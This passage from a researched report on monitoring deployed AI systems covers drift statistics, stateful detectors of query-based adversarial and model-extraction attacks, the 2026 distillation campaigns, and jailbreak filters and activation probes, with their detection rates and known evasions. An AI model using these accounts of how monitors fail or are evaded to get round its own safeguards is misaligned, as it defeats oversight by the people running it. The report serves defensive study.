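Banks have long used a simpler measure for credit scoring, the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts the traffic into groups and compares each group's share in the reference window, r_i, with its share in the current window, c_i:

PSI = sum over groups of (c_i − r_i) × ln(c_i / r_i)

Suppose the insurer's chat assistant used to receive 50% questions about cover, 30% about claims and 20% about account changes. This week the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Cover questions contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) ≈ 0.022 to the index, claims questions contribute 0, and account questions contribute (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.041. The index is the sum, about 0.063.

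By custom, a PSI under 0.1 means no substantial change. The threshold for a significant change varies. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for medical data, sets it at 0.2, and the credit-scoring rule in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets it at 0.25. The insurer would therefore get no alarm and do nothing. Yet requests for account changes have risen by 1,000 in every 10,000 messages, and all of the additional requests could come from people trying to take over customers' accounts.

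The customary levels ignore sample size, so they can miss real changes in a busy service and raise false alarms in a quiet one. If nothing has changed, the index divided by (1/n + 1/m), for windows of n and m messages, roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. With three groups and 10,000 messages in each window, the index exceeds 0.0012 by chance only 5% of the time, so 0.063 is overwhelming evidence of a change. With 100 messages in each window, it exceeds 0.1 by chance about 8% of the time.

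The index also depends on how requests are grouped. If the insurer had counted changes of bank details separately, and their share had risen from 1% to 11% while other account changes stayed at 19%, the same ten-point increase would have given an index of about 0.26. Security teams should put rare, dangerous requests in a separate group.

### How well the tests work

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known comparison of such tests. They trained classifiers on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects. They then altered the test data by adding noise, rotating and zooming the images, removing examples of one class, and making adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a classifier. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of images available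 to the test, from 10 to 10,000.

Raw images have too many dimensions for most tests, so the researchers first reduced each image to a short list of numbers, in several ways. The best way overall was also the cheapest. They took the classifier's own outputs, the probabilities it assigned to each class, and ran a KS test with the Bonferroni correction on each one. To their surprise, this did about as well as MMD on the whole list. The share of changes that it detected depended strongly on how many images had changed:

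| Share of images affected | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The top row matters most for security, because attackers usually account for a small part of traffic. Even with 10,000 images, the test missed a third of the changes that affected one image in ten. The researchers suggest looking for individual outliers in such cases. They worked only with images and left language for later research.

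Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced part of that study, then worked at production scale on a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added artificial drift to the data and ran five tests to detect it. The most reliable was an approximate form of MMD that needs computation proportional to the number of rows, whereas exact MMD compares every pair of rows. For strong drift, it had a true positive rate of 80.4% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. At that false positive rate, an hourly test would give about 23 false alarms in a month without drift.

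The column-by-column KS test, which had done well on images, raised an alarm on every window, whether or not the data had changed. Because of how the researchers drew the windows, columns that behaved like identifiers always differed between the samples. An operator who copies the method from *Failing Loudly* without checking for such columns could get the same result.

The two most promising tests could not reliably separate changed windows from unchanged ones when drift was weak, meaning that the right answer changed in fewer than six rows per thousand. This was true even though the tests had the help of a constructed answer column along with the inputs. In the service described in the first section, harmful requests are hundreds of times rarer than those changed rows, at 100 among 10 million.

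An alarm also does not show whether the change is harmful. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested this on two public chest X-ray classifiers in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. In one experiment, they altered the numbers inside the model only in directions that its final layer ignores, so its outputs stayed the same. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. When they changed the images instead, for example by blurring or darkening them, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

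Signals from the outputs also best predicted how much the models' probability estimates would worsen, while the internal signals did no better than always guessing the average loss. The ranking changed for other measures of harm. Both models had missed the quality threshold the researchers set in advance, so the study is better evidence about monitors than about hospitals. Still, together with *Failing Loudly*, it gives operators of classifiers a good reason to start by monitoring outputs. These are already logged, and a change in them at least affects the results people see.

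### Detection delay and false alarms

A single comparison treats each window on its own, so it can miss a small rise that lasts for months. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence. For each new reading x_t, the operator updates a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here m is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. Readings above m + k raise the total C_t, and readings below it lower the total towards zero. An alarm sounds when C_t exceeds a threshold h.

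The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted these alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. In the eight weeks before that case, the model generated alerts for an average of 9.0% of patients each day. The table applies a CUSUM chart to the study's weekly figures, once with an allowance of 0.5 percentage points and once with none.

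| Week beginning | Patients with an alert | C, allowance 0.5 | C, no allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day −14 | 9.6% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Day −7 | 8.8% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9.4% | 0 | 1.8 |
| Day 7 | 10.6% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Day 14 | 15.2% | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Day 21 | 20.5% | 17.8 | 21.1 |

With the allowance and an alarm level of 5, the chart raises an alarm on day 20, at the end of the third week. Lowering the level to 1 makes the alarm come a week earlier. Also removing the allowance causes a false alarm about a week before the first case. The University of Michigan actually paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many of them.

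Raising the alarm threshold, h, can make false alarms much rarer while delaying detection only slightly. On independent, normally distributed readings, with an allowance of half a standard deviation, a chart with h at four standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 335 readings and takes about 8 readings to detect a rise of one standard deviation. With h at five, it gives a false alarm about once in 930 readings and takes about 10 to detect the same rise. Weekends, holidays and product launches affect real traffic, so operators should expect more false alarms than these figures suggest and set h using their own past data.

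The hospital chart detects a change in alerts, which does not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. The study did not measure accuracy, and hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert.

### Why accuracy needs labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can, in general, infer a classifier's accuracy from the inputs alone. Even an operator with perfect knowledge of past inputs, their correct answers and the new inputs cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without assuming something about the kind of shift. That assumption must be strong enough to determine P(y given x).

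The fraud model shows why. Out of 1,000 past claims, 100 were fraudulent. Garages new to the insurer had handled 80 of the fraudulent claims and 90 of the 900 honest ones. The model simply flags every claim from a new garage, so it made 20 + 90 = 110 errors, a rate of 11%. This month the share of claims from new garages rises from 17% to 31%. At least three explanations fit:

- Fraud has become more common, while fraudsters and honest customers choose garages as before. Then 30% of claims are fraudulent, and the error rate is 13%.
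- New garages have become more popular, and a claim from one is as likely to be fraudulent as before. The error rate is 18%.
- Fraudsters have changed their habits. The error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The inputs are identical in all three cases, so no analysis of them can tell the insurer which one it faces.

Accuracy estimates can still be useful when the assumption behind them holds. Garg and colleagues propose one method, average thresholded confidence. The operator uses labeled past data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model was wrong on 10% of past cases, and 10% of all past cases had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 18% of new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%. In tests on image and text collections, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those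 of earlier methods. The method assumes that confidence falls as errors rise. An attacker who has found inputs on which the model is confidently wrong breaks that assumption, and the estimate stays high while accuracy drops.

### Checking outcomes in hospitals

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known failure that hospitals discovered by checking outcomes themselves. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and the developer had reported AUCs of up to 0.83, according to NHLBI's *Widely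 used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases although it raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct.

A drift test would not have found this, because such tests compare a system with its own past, and a model that performs poorly from its first day can go on doing so without any change in the statistics. Epic and the researchers also labelled sepsis cases differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objected that Epic's analysis defined sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient fell ill, but did not call the analysis wrong.

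Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They used records of cultures, antibiotics and organ function to label every visit without a doctor reading each file. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Part of that lead may be due to the labels, because Epic had trained the new version on the same definition of sepsis that the study used. The figures also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that met the definition within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

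The sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. Precision at those settings ranged from 13% to 26%. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it intended or overwhelm its nurses with alerts, and it would find out only by checking its own outcomes. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

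### Attack or natural change

Drift statistics measure how much the traffic has changed but do not identify the cause. The insurer's PSI of 0.063 would be the same if a new law had prompted honest customers to update their accounts. Hostile requests that fall into the usual groups in the usual proportions leave the PSI at zero, however many there are. In *Failing Loudly*, the test on the classifier's outputs detected the adversarial images 43% of the time with 100 images and 90% with 10,000, but those images were not designed to evade a drift test. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method does not defend against a worst-case attacker.

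A drift alarm can still direct an investigation. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish current inputs from reference inputs, then examined the ones it most confidently classified as current to see what kind of change had taken place. By labelling these inputs, between 0.1% and 1% of the total, they could also tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The insurer should first rule out ordinary causes such as a storm, an advertising campaign, a broken data feed or its own latest update. It could then use the same method to find the 50 messages most typical of the new traffic and ask the account holders whether they had sent them.

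If the insurer then blocks the suspicious accounts, the traffic changes again, and next week's shares will differ from this week's for that reason alone. At the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant asked how to monitor drift when monitoring and intervention follow each other so closely. The report doesn't answer the question. An operator can at least record the time of each intervention next to the drift statistics and keep a reference window from before the first alarm.

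## Detecting attacks spread over many queries

A filter checks one request at a time, and a drift test compares whole populations of requests. Some attacks evade both because each request is harmless by itself and there are too few of them to noticeably change the population's statistics.

Suppose the insurer uses a classifier to check photos of damaged cars for signs of editing, and it rejects a fraudster's doctored photo. He repeatedly makes changes too small to see, resubmits the photo, and keeps the changes that bring it closer to acceptance. After a few thousand attempts, he may have an adversarial example that the classifier accepts. Every photo he submitted looks like an ordinary picture of a car.

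Model extraction is also spread over many queries. A competitor sends the model many inputs, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. With language models, this is usually called distillation. Any one of the inputs could have come from an ordinary customer. Extraction can also hide the search for adversarial examples, because an attacker who has a good copy of a classifier can search on the copy and send the operator only the finished example.

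To detect either attack in progress, the operator has to store earlier queries and compare new ones with them. Researchers call this stateful detection.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. The detector works in four steps.

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Its training gives a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of a picture nearly the same numbers as the original. The detector stores the lists separately for each user, for a limited time.
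2. For a new image, the detector finds the 50 nearest lists from the same user and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary images would trigger it for 0.1% of them.
4. The operator then clears the user's stored lists and can close the account.

The researchers tested the detector on small photographs of objects, against two known attacks. The first needed an average of 325,200 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 6,377 alarms. The second needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off about one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate the design allows, because the store has to refill with 50 images after each alarm. An attacker who used the second attack and lost an account at every alarm would need 288 accounts to produce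 one adversarial example. Storing the images from a user who sends 1,800 a minute for 100 hours takes 5.5 gigabytes, which the researchers priced at 14 cents a month.

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) started from the objection that attackers can easily get new accounts. Their detector compares each query with earlier queries from all users, which requires a much faster search. For speed, it uses fingerprints made with a hash function, like those that protect a log.

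1. Blacklight rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, which removes most tiny alterations.
2. It writes the image as one long row of values, 3,072 for a small colour picture, and hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values together with a secret random number. This gives 3,053 hashes.
3. It keeps the 50 numerically highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. If more than 25 of the 50 also occur in a single stored fingerprint, it flags the query.

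A change to one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces about a third of a hash in the fingerprint. Two unrelated photos share almost no hashes. Searching an index of hashes takes about as long with 100,000 stored images as with 1,000.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. For four of the attacks, it flagged at least 95% of the queries and raised the first alarm after two to seven queries on average. For the fifth, which progresses more slowly, it flagged between 62% and 95%. When the operator refused each flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. A million of its fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes.

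Under the same rule of refusing queries and never closing accounts, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded. The comparison is a little harsh, because the detector was designed for operators who close the account after an alarm. It deletes its stored images after each alarm, so it can flag only about one query in 51, or just under 2%. Still, an operator who cannot enforce bans should not choose a detector that depends on them.

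Both false positive rates were measured on unrelated images, but real customers send the same or similar images more than once. If a policyholder's connection drops and she uploads the same photo again, Blacklight flags the second upload. Chen and colleagues' detector would need about 50 similar photos from her. Raising Blacklight's matching threshold would still leave exact duplicates flagged, and although it would flag fewer near-duplicates, it would also let more of an attack through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors, so some trade-off between false positives and missed attacks will remain however well an operator tunes them.

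### Testing the distances between queries

Extraction queries need not be near-copies of one another, because the attacker wants to learn about the whole model. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks at the overall pattern of distances between a client's queries. Among ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. The extraction attacks of the time started from a few real images and generated more by shifting them in fixed-size steps, so the same few distances kept recurring.

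PRADA keeps a set of past queries for each client and each class that the model can predict. When a new query arrives, it does the following:

1. It measures the distance from the new query to the nearest stored query of the same class, and adds that distance to the client's list.
2. It stores the query itself only if this distance is large enough, so that near-duplicates don't fill the memory. The cut-off is the average of the distances in the set, minus one standard deviation.
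3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it leaves out any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average, and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic from the rest:

W = (sum of a_i × x_(i))² / sum of (x_i − average)²

4. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold.

Here x_(i) are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, and a_i are fixed constants chosen so that W is close to 1 for a normal distribution. Spikes in the distribution of distances lower W.

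On a handwritten-digit classifier, with the threshold at 0.96, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. It took 5,560 queries to detect a third, which began with 5,000 random images. It raised no false alarms on the simulated honest clients. On traffic signs, with a threshold of 0.87, PRADA again raised no false alarms, but it missed one of four attacks. At 0.94 it detected all four, but it also raised many alarms on a harmless series of photos like those a car takes as it approaches a sign. The researchers concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

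PRADA stores whole images, so the memory it needs depends on their size. Storing 6,000 queries from one client takes 1 to 2 megabytes for the digit classifier and about 30 for the sign classifier. At that rate, a million clients of the sign classifier would require about 30 terabytes. For the same number of queries, Chen and colleagues' detector needs about 3 megabytes and Blacklight about 12. *ES Attack* (2020) judged PRADA too slow for a commercial prediction service.

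Attackers who took such detectors into account have since evaded all three, in some cases needing several times as many queries. PRADA also misses several general extraction methods, according to *D-ADD* (2025). The published rates are best read as results against the attacks known at the time. Newer work such as *AdvQDet* (2024) uses the same basic idea, searching the history for the query most similar to the new one.

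### Linking accounts

Chen and colleagues' detector and PRADA both analyse each user's history separately. If an attacker splits the queries evenly across 300 accounts, each history is too short for this to work. Blacklight avoids this problem by pooling all users' queries, but it detects only near-identical inputs, and somebody copying a language model asks a wide range of questions. To detect that kind of copying, the operator has to work out which accounts are part of the same attack before it can examine their combined traffic.

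Four kinds of signal can link them:

- *Payment.* Several accounts use the same card or billing details.
- *Network.* They connect from the same addresses or through the same rented servers.
- *Timing.* They become active together, or one starts when another stops.
- *Prompts.* They send the same template with different details filled in.

The operator can treat each account as a point and draw a line between any two that share a signal, so that groups with many lines stand out. On a large service, a single line is weak evidence of coordination. Suppose one pair of unrelated accounts in 1,000 shares a network range by chance, and one in 10,000 shares a billing detail. If the two coincidences are independent, one pair in 10 million shares both. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so some 50,000 unrelated pairs would share both. The coincidences are also not independent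 in practice. The staff of an honest company may share a card, an office network and working hours, and so form the kind of group the operator is looking for.

A group's behavior therefore matters as much as how tightly its accounts are linked. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends comparing usage with what the subscription would normally support, and looking for new accounts that run at their maximum from the start. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable on its own, but it becomes a sign of distillation when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts,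 all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic reports that the campaigns included requests to grade answers against a marking scheme and to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, both of which are useful for training another model. The insurer's customers ask about their claims and do not make such requests. Repetition alone would be a poor sign of an attack, because the insurer's assistant also sends its supplier the same system prompt at the start of every conversation.

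### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google and OpenAI both disclosed attacks spread over many queries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's main model. The attackers tried to make Gemini reveal its full internal reasoning, which users normally see only as a summary. Google inferred their purpose from the breadth of the questions, which covered many tasks in languages other than English. It reported that its systems recognised the attack in real time, but it did not explain how or name any company.

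The News reports that OpenAI described one such case in a memo to a US House committee. OpenAI had observed users of accounts associated with employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developing ways to reach OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. The memo also described code that collected outputs automatically. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. The passages quoted in the press do not include the number of accounts or exchanges.

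Eleven days later, Anthropic gave the most detailed account, accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so the companies would have needed false accounts or intermediaries. Euronext reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. In September, Anthropic published further cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September figures below come from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

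| Accused | Disclosed | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | February | not given | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 3,500 | over 151 million | about 43,000 |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 5,380 | over 23 million | about 4,300 |

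The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so they can't be added together. In the June case, the average account sent about 26 messages a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. On the busiest day of the September case, the average account sent about 850.

In the February cases, each company's activity showed different signs. DeepSeek's accounts, which produced over 150,000 of the exchanges, sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Moonshot's accounts produced over 3.4 million exchanges, but they were of several types and used several routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. MiniMax's accounts produced over 13 million exchanges and were still active when Anthropic found them. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

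In one of the September cases, according to Free Press Journal, Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own, and kept the exchanges as training data. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Questions from real customers follow no template, so this method leaves fewer traces in the text, and an operator has to rely more on account and network data to detect it.

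### How strong the evidence is

An accusation of distillation combines three claims, and the logs support some better than others. The first is that the accounts worked together. Shared payments and synchronised traffic are good evidence of this, and an operator can observe both directly.

The second is that a particular company controlled them. Anthropic says it matched details in the requests to specific DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that other companies had observed the same actors in some cases. Such details could be decisive, but Anthropic only described them, so outsiders cannot check the match. Commercial resellers make attribution harder. One network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two in its totals.

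The third claim is that the answers were used to train a rival model. That training happens on the rival's computers, where the operator has no logs. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. This evidence makes training a plausible purpose but doesn't show how much the finished model gained from the answers.

The US agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They name six companies, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four in the table. Their advisory has at least one date error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025, among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The error doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of the details.

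Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on either accusation, and neither DeepSeek nor its parent company immediately responded about OpenAI's memo. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. It also raises the objection that American companies trained their own models on pirated books and scraped web pages. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero, and describes its talk of theft as "somewhat loaded". These objections concern whether copying is wrong and who is entitled to judge it, and largely do not dispute the evidence of coordinated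 accounts.

### Responses and their cost to honest users

A rate limit works best when the operator ties it to something scarcer than an account. The insurer could accept 20 photos per claim, which few honest customers would exceed. A fraudster who needs 14,720 attempts would then have to open 736 claims. A company that sells general access to a language model has no natural equivalent of a claim. To restrict the accounts in Anthropic's June case, it would need a limit below 26 messages a day, which would drive away many paying customers.

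Less detailed outputs have had mixed results against model copying. Juuti and colleagues found that returning only a classifier's answer, without the probabilities behind it, had almost no effect on how often the copy agreed with the original, although it made the copy less useful for preparing adversarial examples. In *ES Attack*, rounding the probabilities lowered the accuracy of a copied photo classifier only from 80.8% to 80.3%. Returning just the highest probabilities lowered it to 69.6%, but for handwritten digits the copy became more accurate under both defences. Less detailed outputs are also less useful to honest users. Claims staff need a fraud score to decide which claims to investigate first, and a deployer that receives only labels cannot use confidence to estimate accuracy. When a supplier hides a language model's reasoning, users have less information for checking an answer.

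The agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. Google says it already has defences that can degrade a copy. False positives are most troubling with this countermeasure, because honest users have no way of knowing that they are getting worse answers, whereas somebody whose account is closed can complain. Suppose that 24,000 of a service's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, and that a monitor flags 95% of those and 0.5% of the honest ones. It flags 22,800 fraudulent accounts and about 49,900 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the accounts that receive worse answers are honest. An operator should alter answers only for groups of accounts that it has linked by several independent signals.

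Identity checks make each account more expensive, which deters small attackers more than large ones. If a false account that passes the check costs $10, the 288 accounts in Chen and colleagues' experiment would cost $2,880 for one doctored picture, more than many repair claims are worth. At the same price, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which false accounts used most often. This makes access more troublesome for the students and researchers those programmes were created for.

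Bans can hurt honest users more than attackers. Anthropic reports that when it closes one account in a reseller's network, another takes its place, while an honest business may lose a product that depends on the model. Chen and colleagues chose a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, which would be far too high for automatic bans. If the errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Li and colleagues propose refusing only the flagged query, so each false alarm would block only one upload.

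None of these measures stops a company from buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have done this. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic accuses SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, of training on Claude transcripts from data vendors. If the people who had the conversations were using the service normally, the operator's logs contain no attack to detect.

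## Detecting misuse in conversations

Copying a model takes thousands of queries, but a single conversation can help somebody break into a company. Looking for repeated queries therefore does little to detect this kind of misuse, and a provider also has to judge what people are using its model for. This is difficult because a security engineer and a thief may ask the same question in the same words.

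Large providers detect misuse in stages. The early stages are fast, use little compute and cover most traffic, though some traffic passes through no filter at all. The later stages are slow and cover only a small part of the traffic.

| Stage | Material | Timing | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Text of the request and the answer | During the answer | Refuse the request or stop the answer |
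| Activation probes | Numbers that the model computes internally | During the answer | Pass the exchange to a stronger filter |
| Automated review | Whole conversations, or groups of them | Afterwards | Flag cases for staff |
| Account review | Everything one account, or a linked group, has done | Afterwards | Warn, restrict or close the account |
| Human investigation | Selected conversations and outside evidence | Days or weeks | Close accounts, notify victims, improve the filters |

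Only the first two stages can prevent an answer from reaching the user. They also have the least information, because the purpose of a conversation may become clear only later, or only in comparison with many other conversations.

### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic published the most detailed account of such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it has been trained to refuse. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field, because making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

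They built the filters in four steps.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in plain language. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, and helping somebody acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and a model adds new jailbreak attempts.
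4. Two language models train on the results, along with a large pool of harmless text. One becomes the input classifier, which judges the request. The other becomes the output classifier, which judges the answer.

Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier must assess the answer before it is complete. After each token t, it estimates p(harmful | tokens 1 to t), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given what the model has written so far. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

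The researchers tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack one of them, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The exercise also exposed an ordinary programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. However, the prototype refused about 44% of normal traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

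The practical version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the system blocked from 14% to 95%. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. This version faced only automated tests. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on a different system, which did not have the low refusal rate.

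### Reading the model's activations

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the cost with a probe. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The model computes these anyway, so a monitor can reuse them almost for free. A linear probe turns them into a score:

z_t = w · x_t + b

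Here x_t holds the activations for token t, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled conversations. A high z_t suggests harmful content. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

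Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first was to average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word cannot raise an alarm by itself. The second was to give most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. This was needed because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph. A probe that learned to score every token in such an answer as harmful would also raise alarms on harmless answers with the same opening. With the weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless.

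The finished system works like this:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is answering.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier reads the answer together with the question. (The older output classifier read the answer alone.)
3. The system combines the two scores, 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to one of its models, recording the verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The next table compares it with three other designs. A serious jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

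| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

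The clearest gain is in cost. The new system costs 3.5% as much to run as the previous classifiers. If those classifiers added about 24% to the guarded model's running cost, as in the 2025 test, the new system would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the systems differ in other ways.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own comparison shows a smaller improvement. In it, the previous generation's rate was only 0.073%, and two of the designs had lower rates than the final one.

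The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found three or four serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, though this took substantial effort.

### Google's probes for Gemini

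Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any monitor to identify because people who defend networks ask about the same weaknesses as people who attack them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) monitored only users' inputs and compared several probes with language models prompted to act as monitors.

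| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Harmful requests missed* | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
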